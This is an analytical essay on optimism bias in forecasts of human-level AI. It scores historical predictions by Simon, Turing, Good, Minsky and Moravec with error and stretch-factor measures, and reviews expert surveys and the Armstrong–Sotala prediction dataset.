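# Optimism bias in AI forecasts made fifteen to twenty-five years ahead

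## What it means for a long-range forecast to run too early

Since the 1950s, researchers have forecast human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Many of them named a date fifteen to twenty-five years away. For the forecasts made before about 1990, those dates have passed without human-level AI arriving. This record has raised the suspicion of an optimism bias, a systematic tendency to predict that an event will arrive earlier than it does. "Optimistic" here means only "too early", so a forecaster who dreads human-level AI can still be optimistic about its date.

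A chess forecast from the same period is easier to measure because its outcome is on record. On 14 November 1957, the economist Herbert Simon gave a talk, written with the computer scientist Allen Newell, to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The talk, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), made four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist reproduces in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). A digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competition. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and one would write music that critics took seriously. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. The chess prediction took almost forty years to come true. In May 1997, the IBM supercomputer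 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match.

The horizon of a forecast is the number of years between the day someone makes it and the date it names. Simon's horizon was ten years. The error is the actual year minus the forecast year, so 1997 − 1967 = 30 years, and a positive error means that the forecast ran too early. The stretch factor is the ratio of the actual waiting time to the forecast waiting time: 40 / 10 = 4. The two measures are tied together, since

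stretch factor = 1 + error / horizon,

but they rank forecasts differently. An error of thirty years on a horizon of a hundred gives a stretch factor of only 1.3. Simon seems to have preferred the ratio: according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, an encyclopedia entry, he put his own miss at a factor of 4.

This score depends on the start date and on what counts as success. Counting from publication in 1958 gives a factor of 3.9. The encyclopedia entry gives the target as beating "a grand master", which a computer first did under tournament conditions in 1988, and that would lower the factor to 3.1. People also argued at the time about whether the 1997 win counted, since Kasparov's title was not at stake. Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, objected that Deep Blue would probably have lost in the preliminary rounds of a real championship, because its makers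 had built it to beat one man. On any of these readings, the forecast ran too early by a factor of three or more.

The other three predictions are harder to judge. The mailing-list post that Crocker was answering, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, credited the theorem to software from Argonne National Laboratory, which in 1996 solved a problem that had been open for more than sixty years. That would be a stretch factor of 3.9, though a strict judge could object that the software proved the result but did not discover it, since Herbert Robbins had posed the problem in the 1930s. The post named no candidate for the music prediction and called the psychology prediction "not easy to assess".

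Chess also produced a forecast that was too late. Around 1973, the chess player David Levy speculated that no program would gain the title of International Master before the turn of the century, and he thought an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, as Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* recounts. Levy allowed at least twenty-seven years for a lower standard of play than Deep Blue reached in twenty-four, a stretch factor below 0.9. Since the same narrow, checkable milestone produced one forecast that was far too early and one that was too late, a single miss of either kind cannot establish a bias.

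### Bias, overconfidence and clustering

Critics of AI forecasts often run together three faults that need different evidence and different remedies.

Bias means that the errors tend to fall in the same direction. If forecasters name dates for many separate events and most of the events arrive later than forecast, the forecasts have an optimism bias, and the remedy is to move the dates later.

Overconfidence means that the ranges are too narrow. Suppose a forecaster gives date ranges for ten events, each meant to contain the true date with 80% probability. About eight of the ranges should contain the true date. If only four do, the forecaster is overconfident, even if three of the six misses were too early and three too late. The ranges need to be wider, and moving them all later would not help.

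In 1970 the mathematician I. J. Good expected a machine far beyond any human intellect "c. 1994 ± 10", according to Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project. That range ended in 2004 with no such machine, but a single miss cannot show whether the central date was too early or the range too narrow. The same study includes a 1977 forecast by the AI pioneer John McCarthy of "five to 500 years", or 1982 to 2477. That range is hardly overconfident, but it is too wide to be of much use for planning.

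Clustering means that forecasters all predict the same number of years until an event. A group that agrees may be correct, but if forecasters keep giving the same number as years pass, their forecasts cannot all be right. The table below works through an invented case in which forecasters always say "twenty years" and the event happens in 2000.

| Forecast made | Date named | Actual wait (years) | Error (years) | Stretch factor |
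| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1950 | 1970 | 50 | +30 | 2.5 |
| 1960 | 1980 | 40 | +20 | 2.0 |
| 1970 | 1990 | 30 | +10 | 1.5 |
| 1980 | 2000 | 20 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1990 | 2010 | 10 | −10 | 0.5 |

The same habit produces forecasts that are much too early, then one that is exactly right, then one that is too late. Anyone who checked the record in 1995 would have found that all three forecasts then due had failed, and might have concluded that the forecast from 1990 should be pushed later too, which would have made it less accurate. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) found only weak evidence that real AI forecasts cluster around twenty years ahead.

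### Dates and probabilities

A median forecast is the year by which a forecaster or group gives an event a 50% chance of having happened. Good median forecasts should therefore be too early about half the time, so one median date passing without the event is not evidence of a fault. A long run of medians for unrelated events would count against the forecasters if nearly all of them were too early.

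A forecast that gives only a year, with no probability, is much harder to judge. As AI Impacts points out, one person may "predict" the year in which human-level AI becomes more likely than not, and another the year by which it seems almost certain, and these can be very far apart. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. Among people from a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a common label for human-level AI), the median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2065. A respondent with those views who was asked only "when?" could honestly have given any of the three. If the answer was 2022, a critic would now count it as a failed forecast, even though the respondent saw only a 10% chance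 of high-level machine intelligence by then.

Most older forecasts don't state how confident the forecasters were. Muehlhauser notes that the earliest known survey of experts, from 1972, apparently had no question about the respondents' confidence. Simon's talk gave no percentages either. But Simon called the claims behind the predictions "very strong assertions", so it seems fair to read "within ten years" as a probability well above 50%. That reading makes the miss worse than if Simon had given the same date as a median forecast.

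"Median" also has a second meaning in surveys, where it usually refers to the middle respondent's answer. Across all of Müller and Bostrom's groups, the median answer for the 50% year was 2040, while the average was 2081. Respondents could choose any year from the time of the survey up to 5000, and a few very late answers can raise an average considerably.

The larger surveys that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016 add another step, in which an analyst turns the answers into a single forecast. In the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), with 2,778 researchers, some respondents gave a year for a fixed probability and others gave a probability for a fixed year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each person supplies three pairs of year and probability. The analyst fits a continuous curve to each person's three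 points, then combines the curves into one. The published median is the year at which the combined curve crosses 50%. Both the fitting and the combining involve judgement, so the headline year depends partly on the analyst's choices.

### Why human-level AI is harder to score than a milestone

Human-level AI may arrive without a definite date and score like those of Deep Blue's win. The first obstacle to dating it is that people use the same term for different events. Müller and Bostrom defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* sets a much higher bar, under which HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The two definitions are easy to confuse, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting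 and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, attaches the "most human professions" wording to AI Impacts' results.

Wording can move the answer by decades even within one survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal report of the 2023 round, gives a 50% chance that machines outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations are fully automatable by 2116. The sixty-nine-year gap is nearly three times the longest horizon considered here, though one would expect the two dates to be close because occupations are made of tasks.

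AI Impacts also told its respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". That is sensible for a question about technology, but HLMI could then arrive without anyone seeing it in use, and a scorer would have to judge what machines could do if deployed. Experts already disagree about whether a similar event has happened. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system at least as good as a well-trained human over a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones outside its training, and 22.3% answered that AGI already exists.

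Some forecasters do not define what they are predicting. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the *State of AI Report 2026* with the prediction "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could score it a year later. Lee contrasts it with the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which defines AGI as outperforming the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast was 2050. A reader cannot tell how much of the 23-year gap reflects different definitions of AGI rather than different expectations about AI.

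The same panel's narrower questions are far easier to settle. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. That question will have a numerical answer, and it specifies a benchmark, a success rate and a task length.

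Two further problems would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition. First, human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once, so a hundred forecasts of it share a single outcome. If they all run early, that is much weaker evidence of bias than a hundred early forecasts of unrelated events. Second, until the event happens, we can calculate only a lower limit for the stretch factor. Good's 1970 forecast had a horizon of twenty-four years, and fifty-six had passed by 2026, so its stretch factor is at least 2.3.

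### The inside view and the outside view

Forecasters who take the inside view reason from the details of the case at hand. Simon did this in a 1957 talk, basing the ten-year predictions on a program that proved theorems, a machine that played a fair game of checkers, another that composed music, and the pace of research. When an academic asked for a citation for the chess forecast four decades later, Simon (1998), in *Re: citation needed for your prediction about chess*, recommended reading the entire article to understand the reasons for it.

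Taking the outside view means judging a forecast by how similar past cases turned out, rather than by its details. Forecasters in 1957 could learn almost nothing about AI this way, because the field was about a year old and no forecasts had come due. There are now decades of forecasts to check. Muehlhauser describes a common argument of this kind, that people have repeatedly over-hyped AI, so today's projections are probably too optimistic as well. The argument is attractive because it requires no opinion about current systems, but anyone using it must decide which past cases are similar, and that choice can determine the answer. Candidates include forecasts of human-level AI from the 1960s, forecasts of chess and other milestones, and forecasts of unrelated technologies.

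The choice matters because experts' forecasts have moved into the range where the old ones failed. In the latest round of the AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, the median forecast for HLMI was 2042, eighteen years ahead, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). If that forecast had the same stretch factor as Simon's chess prediction, HLMI would arrive around 2096. With a stretch factor of one half, it would arrive around 2033. Recent experience gives some reason to take the earlier date seriously. Todd's *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of AI progress and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions), AI researchers and the general public had all underestimated it.

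Are long-range AI forecasts really biased toward early dates, or do they only seem so because of which forecasts survive and when people check them? If the bias is real, would it apply to a forecast made today?

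## Predictions of human-level AI that came due before 2015

Much of the evidence for an optimism bias comes from a few public statements made in the 1950s and 1960s. Later writers often repeat these statements without their context. Muehlhauser tracked down many of the originals and often found that they differed from the secondary accounts. The exact wording affects both what each person forecast and how wrong the forecast was.

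### Turing and Simon

The oldest forecast usually cited is Alan Turing's, from 1950. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. *AI prediction case study 1* shortens this to a forecast that an AI will pass the Turing test by 2000, which sounds bolder than the original. Fooling three interrogators in ten for five minutes is much easier than achieving human-level AI. Large language models did so in published tests in the mid-2020s, so the forecast was about twenty-five years too early on a fifty-year horizon, a stretch factor of 1.5.

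Herbert Simon's best-known forecast of general machine ability comes from a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation. He wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The forecast came due in 1980 and was still unfulfilled in 2026, 66 years after the essay, so its stretch factor (actual time divided by forecast time) is at least 3.3.

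Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in some work. Simon's examples included operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of unstructured problem solving, and face-to-face services. But in economics, people can have a comparative advantage even in work that machines do better. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, gives the textbook case of someone who is better than a colleague at both management and secretarial work but may still do best to leave the secretarial work to the colleague. Simon could therefore consistently believe that machines would be able to do every job and that people would go on doing many of them. He separated the two claims, beginning one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically".

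The technological claim did not come true. It is weaker than AI Impacts' definition of HLMI, which also involves cost, but it seems close enough to human-level AI to count.

The economic claim did much better. Langlois judges that the essay's predictions about work "hold up remarkably well", and teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call the essay remarkably prescient compared with most other predictions. Langlois also gives Simon's target year as 1985. Using that date for the technological claim would lower its minimum stretch factor to 2.6.

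### I. J. Good's four dates

I. J. Good published at least four forecasts between 1959 and 1970, so it is possible to trace how one person revised his estimates. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a report based on a lecture at IBM the previous December, Good guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about thirteen to thirty years, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. "Really useful" was a high standard, because Good thought that a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it approached a critical size, and that a good enough machine could then design better ones.

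Good's margin of error amounted to a stretch factor of between 0.67 and 1.5, but the true figure is at least 3.4. Good supported the forecast by arguing that electronic components would be perhaps a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, and that engineers could select designs intelligently, whereas evolution had worked blindly. Good also acknowledged that the enormous number of neurons in the human cortex counted against the forecast.

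Good's twenty-year estimate applied only if someone built the brain within the next hundred years, which he considered "odds on", or more likely than not. If he put that chance at 60% and regarded 1979 as the midpoint of the range, the forecast implied only a 30% chance that an artificial brain would exist by 1979. On this reading, the forecast was still too optimistic, but much less so than a flat prediction of 1979.

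Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought that engineers who had built a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of "the baby Newton" for a little more money. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a better one. Good's guess for all this was 1978, with no margin of error on the date, at a cost of 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $50 million to $5 billion. Good added that these expectations might be wrong and that machine intelligence might hit a ceiling, though it probably would not.

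In a forecast usually dated to 1965, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, within the twentieth century. This is compatible with Good's earlier guess of 1978, though it looks like a retreat, because someone whose best guess is 1978 should also think that arrival by 2000 is more likely than not. According to a note in the monograph containing the forecast, Good (1966), the first draft was complete in April 1963 and the revision in May 1964, so Good was writing it soon after publishing the 1978 guess.

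Good made his main revision in 1970, when he moved the central date to 1994, fifteen years later than he had forecast in 1959. The expected wait had grown from twenty years to twenty-four. This revision was in the right direction but far too small.

### Minsky and the quotation in *Life*

Marvin Minsky, who helped found the field, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". This forecast is hard to score because it is hedged with "may" and has no date. If "our lifetime" meant Minsky's own, it came due at his death in 2016, fifty-five years later. In 1967 Minsky was more definite, writing that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". A generation is perhaps twenty-five or thirty years, which puts the date in the 1990s.

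The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not genuine. In a November 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in "three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". Even at eight years, the stretch factor would be at least 7, far worse than for any other forecast in the record.

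Muehlhauser collects several reasons to distrust the quotation. Minsky wrote a long denial at the time, and in an interview from the 1990s called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and said the robot could roam the moon for months, when by one historian's account it could barely get down a straight corridor.

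Minsky's own account of the period also calls for some caution. In the interview, he recalled agreeing with John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest evidence Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, though McCarthy was already talking of five to five hundred years by 1972. Minsky may have been more hopeful in 1970 than he later remembered, but a disputed quotation in an unreliable article shouldn't count toward anyone's score.

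### Scoring the public forecasts

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the last of the well-known forecasts to come due before 2015. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec extended the trend in computer power and predicted that supercomputers would match the human brain by about 2010. Moravec estimated that the brain's work needed about ten trillion operations a second. Supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s, sooner than predicted, but human-level AI did not follow.

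| Year made | Forecaster | Claim | Horizon (years) | Minimum stretch factor in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1950 | Turing | Interrogators misidentify the machine at least 30% of the time after five minutes | 50 | 1.5 (final) |
| 1959 | Good | "Really useful" artificial brain, if anyone builds one within a century | 20 | 3.4 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines capable of "any work that a man can do" | 20 | 3.3 |
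| 1961 | Minsky | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime" | about 55 | 1.2 |
| 1962 | Good | Machine as able as Newton that designs better machines, 1978 | 16 | 4.0 |
| 1965 | Good | Ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" by 2000 | 35 | 1.7 |
| 1967 | Minsky | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" within a generation | 25 to 30 | 2.0 to 2.4 |
| 1970 | Good | Ultraintelligent machine, "c. 1994 ± 10" | 24 | 2.3 |
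| 1988 | Moravec | Computer power, and with it intelligence, to match a human | 22 | 1.7 |

Except for Turing's, the factors are lower limits and will keep rising until human-level AI arrives. If the minority of researchers who think AGI already exists are right, the factors are close to final.

The last column is not evidence of a trend in forecasters' skill. Simon was off by a factor of at least 3.3 and Moravec by at least 1.7, but Moravec's forecast was only thirty-eight years old in 2026. When Simon's was that old, in 1998, its minimum factor was 38 / 20 = 1.9, not much worse than Moravec's. Longer horizons also lower the factor, as the figures for Good's 1965 forecast and Minsky's 1961 remark show.

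### The survey of 1972

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), published in *Nature* in February, summarised a 1972 poll of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Respondents were asked how many years would pass before a computing system showed "intelligence at adult human level". The poll therefore did not depend on who chose to make predictions in public. Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, cautioned that an objective basis for such forecasts was "lacking at present".

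Muehlhauser gives the results as 27% for twenty years or less, 32% for twenty to fifty years and 42% for more than fifty. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post Stuart wrote on behalf of the researcher Kaj Sotala, lists the underlying counts, which total sixty-three answers and put the last group at 41%. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* prints numbers very similar to these counts as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they are probably counts of people as well.

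| Answer | Respondents | Date implied | Score in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 0 | 1977 | |
| 10 years | 1 | 1982 | Too early, by a factor of at least 5.4 |
| 20 years | 16 | 1992 | Too early, by a factor of at least 2.7 |
| 50 years | 20 | 2022 | Too early, by a factor of at least 1.1 |
| More than 50 years | 26 | After 2022 | Not shown wrong |

The median answer was fifty years. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that this is longer than the medians in almost all later surveys, which are mostly thirty to forty years. When Grace was writing, nearly three quarters of the predictions had not yet come due. On the usual view that human-level AI had not arrived by 2022, the fifty-year predictions have since failed too, but only just. Some of the people who made them may have expected it earlier, because the poll seems to have offered only five options, and someone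 who expected human-level AI in thirty-five years might have had to choose fifty.

Only 17 of the 63 respondents (about 27%) chose twenty years or less. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that early AI researchers as a group expected success within twenty years. It also casts further doubt on Darrach's article, published two years earlier, which called "give us 15 years" a common remark among people in the field. Darrach may, however, have been talking to a more hopeful set of people.

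In the post, Sotala cites the survey as some support for the view that outspoken researchers were more optimistic than their colleagues, but admits that it is a single data point. Timing could also explain the difference. Most of the famous forecasts are from 1967 or earlier, and by 1972 everyone had seen several more years of slow progress. The forecast closest in date to the survey is Good's from 1970. Its horizon of twenty-four years was less than half the survey's median, but one forecast is not much to compare with.

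Besides lacking a question about confidence, the survey is poorly documented. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, Michie's article gives little detail about the method and does not make clear whether Michie ran the poll. Readers cannot tell how the organisers chose the sixty-seven people or how many others declined. Even so, the survey has far more respondents than the rest of the early record. Grace counts only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the main collection of published forecasts.

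### Caution after 1973 and the boom in expert systems

Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. Some historians date the first "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest, to around 1973. The US defence research agency DARPA cut its support around then, and a critical report by James Lighthill led the British government to end funding at all but two universities. But the AI researcher Nils Nilsson remembered 1975 to 1985 as boom years. The histories Muehlhauser read do agree that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had begun to see how hard human-level AI would be and become wary of promising it.

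Papers from the time fit that account. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) described machines as "still remote" from intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought. The dates they requested from experts were for prototypes and commercial versions of particular products. Michie made a similar distinction, writing that primitive "working models" of a system that could plan, perceive and recover from its mistakes seemed "not very far off", but did not discuss how much longer near-human performance would take.

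Researchers may have had reasons for caution besides past failures. In June 1972 Michie and nine others met at Villa Serbelloni in Italy to discuss threats that machine intelligence might pose to humanity. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a historical study of the meeting, argues that the participants were disingenuous when they said it was too early to speculate about the social effects of their work, and that threats to their funding were part of the reason. The argument concerns social effects rather than dates, but it is a reason to doubt that every modest public statement from the 1970s was a sincere forecast.

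Excitement returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. One of the first to succeed commercially helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. This boom produced hardly any failed forecasts of human-level AI, because people mainly hoped for useful narrow programs.

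In the collection of published predictions Muehlhauser examined, only three individual forecasts of human-level AI date from between 1971 and 1992. Moravec made two of them and the AI scientist David Waltz made the third. All three were extrapolations of computer power and had little to do with expert systems. Some press coverage was more enthusiastic. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but most of it described how difficult even simple programs were to build. In it, Patrick Winston, a leading AI researcher, worried that a fad would create "romantic expectations" and end in disappointment, as had happened before.

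The term "AI winter" came from AI researchers. Senior researchers used it on a panel in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn their colleagues that expectations were too high.

This caution lasted for decades. In 2006 Dartmouth College hosted a conference fifty years after the workshop there that launched the field. The organisers asked the audience, which included all the surviving participants from 1956, for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports 123 answers. Only nine people said twenty-five years or less, while 41% said more than fifty years and another 41% said never. If that question had come due by now, the respondents' main risk would have been predicting too late a date.

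### How few people the record rests on

Five people made the nine public forecasts in the table, and Good made four of them. The five did not form their views separately. When Minsky made his 1961 remark about machines surpassing people, he added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. Most of the forecasts also drew on the same small set of early programs.

Other well-informed people were doubtful at the time. Good recalled that around 1950 most scientists had denied that intelligent machinery was feasible. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant in the 1956 workshop, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever came. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, heard Minsky's bets on future machines at a panel discussion in 1961 and asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"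 Neither Shannon nor Pierce named a year, so their views can't be included in a table of forecasts. According to Muehlhauser, the vast majority of early AI publications don't mention how soon human-level AI might come.

Muehlhauser thinks he might well have shared Simon and Minsky's optimism if he had studied the field at the time for fewer than fifteen hours, mostly with optimistic experts. With more than forty hours, his view would probably have been closer to Shannon's and Pierce's, especially after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of the field. He admits that this is a guess made with hindsight.

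The record is good evidence that a few prominent researchers were much too early. It is weaker evidence about AI researchers in general, because the only broad sample of them gave considerably later dates. The gap between the two sets of forecasts will remain large even if human-level AI is still some time away. If it arrives in 2042, the median date in the most recent AI Impacts survey, the wait will have been 4.1 times as long as Simon forecast and 1.4 times as long as the median answer from 1972.

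## The collection of 95 predictions and the cluster at twenty years

Five people's forecasts are too few to show whether AI forecasters habitually name dates about twenty years away. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for this habit in a much larger collection of published predictions. They reported that predictions by both experts and non-experts clustered fifteen to twenty-five years ahead, and took this as a sign that recent forecasts were no better than the ones that had already failed. Later work found serious faults in parts of this analysis.

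### From 257 statements to 95 dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, funded by the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), searched the literature for predictions about AI made since 1950. They gathered 257, using a definition of "prediction" broad enough to include arguments that computers cannot think because they have no bodies. Only 95 gave some sort of date for human-level AI, by which Armstrong and Sotala meant a machine with cognitive performance comparable to a human's.

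Very few of the 95 came as a year with a 50% probability attached. To make them comparable, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year:

- For a range of years, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- For a year with a stated probability of 50%, he took that year.
- For a group of experts, he took the answer of the median expert.
- If a forecaster gave a date only for partial AI, or only for AI far beyond human level, he used that date unchanged. There were few such cases, with roughly equal numbers of each.

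Applying the rules required judgement. "Within forty years" can be read as a deadline, which puts the forecast forty years ahead, or as a range starting at the date of the forecast, whose midpoint is twenty years ahead and inside the cluster. Armstrong read extracts from the sources to settle such cases. The midpoint rule can also produce dates that nobody had in mind, such as 2229 for John McCarthy's "five to 500 years" from 1977.

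In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong published the list and invited others to make their own estimates, preferably from a copy that omitted his. The list includes his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he counted as non-expert and no longer stood by.

### How strong the cluster is

Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Of these, 21 expert predictions (34%) and 13 non-expert predictions (39%) named a date 16 to 25 years ahead, for a total of 34 out of 95 (36%). Armstrong's earlier blog post on the same data, *AI timeline predictions* (August 2012), gives a figure of 40% after leaving out forecasts more than 75 years ahead.

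Nearly two thirds of the forecasts fell outside the window of fifteen to twenty-five years. Twelve were for dates more than 75 years ahead, and experts' forecasts commonly differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala thought this disagreement was strong evidence that experts were forecasting badly. They concluded that everyone should be far less certain about AI timelines, which addresses overconfidence rather than bias.

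The choice of window probably exaggerates the cluster. In the blog post, Armstrong set out to check the stereotype that new technologies are always twenty to thirty years away. The data did not quite fit that range, and he noted that fifteen to twenty-five years would fit better. In any collection of forecasts, some ten-year window will hold more than the others, so a researcher who picks the window after seeing the data will find a stronger cluster than one who fixes it beforehand.

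Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found that experts' forecasts looked almost identical to everyone else's, which suggested that expertise didn't help. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this comparison to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The public spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It did have one for forecasts based on "expert authority", which seems to have meant that the forecaster relied on an expert's intuition, their own or someone else's, without giving further reasons. Of the 95 forecasts, 62 had that label and 33 did not.

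An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore end up among the non-experts. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and three other people appeared in both groups. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the unreliable *Life* article about Shakey, appeared among the experts. Grace found only about ten obviously misplaced entries, but thought these were enough to make the result of little use as evidence about experts.

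The error does not affect the overall figure of 34 in 95, which does not depend on these labels. But the cluster looked weaker when Armstrong recounted the forecasts for Grace's article, dividing the forecasters into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. Again 36% of the forecasts fell in the favoured range, but that range was now ten to twenty-five years, five years wider than before. The share varied from 13% to 54% between groups. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", though he still saw a preference for those years in every group except the last.

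The two counts are not strictly comparable, because the recount seems to have used an edited version of the collection. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the editors removed survey results, duplicates, forecasts the same person made less than ten years apart, and entries that did not seem to be about general AI. They also added some forecasts the original search had missed. The collection shrank from 95 entries to 65, but the median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030.

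Changing how the statements were read made more difference. AI Impacts recorded the first year by which each statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not, and the median of those years was 2037. For some people, the recorded year can be much later than the year they expect AI. Someone who expects AI by 2020 will also agree that it will exist by 2060, and if they are asked only about 2060, that year is recorded.

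Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 entries in the edited collection still came from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, eighteen from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and twenty-three from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. MIRI had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of MIRI's founders belonged to the futurist circle. Muehlhauser suspects that the searchers mostly collected the forecasts that were easy for them to find, and that people with contacts in machine learning might have collected quite different ones. In his own reading, he came across several suitable forecasts that the collection lacks.

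### What a fixed distance implies

Suppose the cluster does reflect a real habit, and someone says "twenty years" every year from 1955 to 2034, making eighty forecasts of an event that happens in 2035. The sixty forecasts from 1955 to 2014 gave dates that were too early, the one from 2015 was exactly right, and the nineteen from 2016 to 2034 were too late. The errors run in one-year steps from 60 years too early to 19 years too late, so the forecast dates are on average 20.5 years too early.

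The table shows how the score changes if the event comes at other times.

| Event happens | Forecasts made | Too early | Exactly right | Too late | Average error (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 19 | −9.5 |
| 1995 | 40 | 20 | 1 | 19 | +0.5 |
| 2015 | 60 | 40 | 1 | 19 | +10.5 |
| 2035 | 80 | 60 | 1 | 19 | +20.5 |

The number of late forecasts stops at nineteen, while the number of early ones grows by one for each further year without the event. The forecaster's habit, which is the same in every row, therefore looks pessimistic if the event comes quickly and optimistic if it comes slowly.

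Human-level AI is usually considered not to have arrived yet, more than seventy years after 1955. If so, most "twenty years" forecasts from that period must have been too early, but a new one would not necessarily be.

### Other explanations for the cluster

The collection cannot show whether forecasters kept saying "twenty years" or happened to agree on a date. Most of the forecasts were made within about twenty years of one another, and their median date was 2030. Anyone who named 2030 between 2005 and 2012 was looking 18 to 25 years ahead and so added to the cluster. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has called 2029 his "consistent" prediction for a computer passing the Turing test. Someone who keeps to one date like this predicts a shorter wait each year, not a constant twenty years.

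AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds that forecasts made before and after 2000 looked about equally far ahead. But all six forecasts made before 1980 fell below the overall median distance of thirty years. If each had an even chance of doing so, all six would fall below it one time in 64. That calculation assumes the forecasts were independent, but the early forecasters were not independent of one another.

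Even a forecast that always stays twenty years away can be reasonable. Suppose an event has a 3.4% chance of happening in any year. The chance that it still hasn't happened after twenty years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so the correct median forecast is twenty years. If ten years then pass without the event, the yearly chance is still 3.4%, so the correct median forecast is still twenty years. AI Impacts makes the more general point that some sensible beliefs about the date of AI look the same after time has passed.

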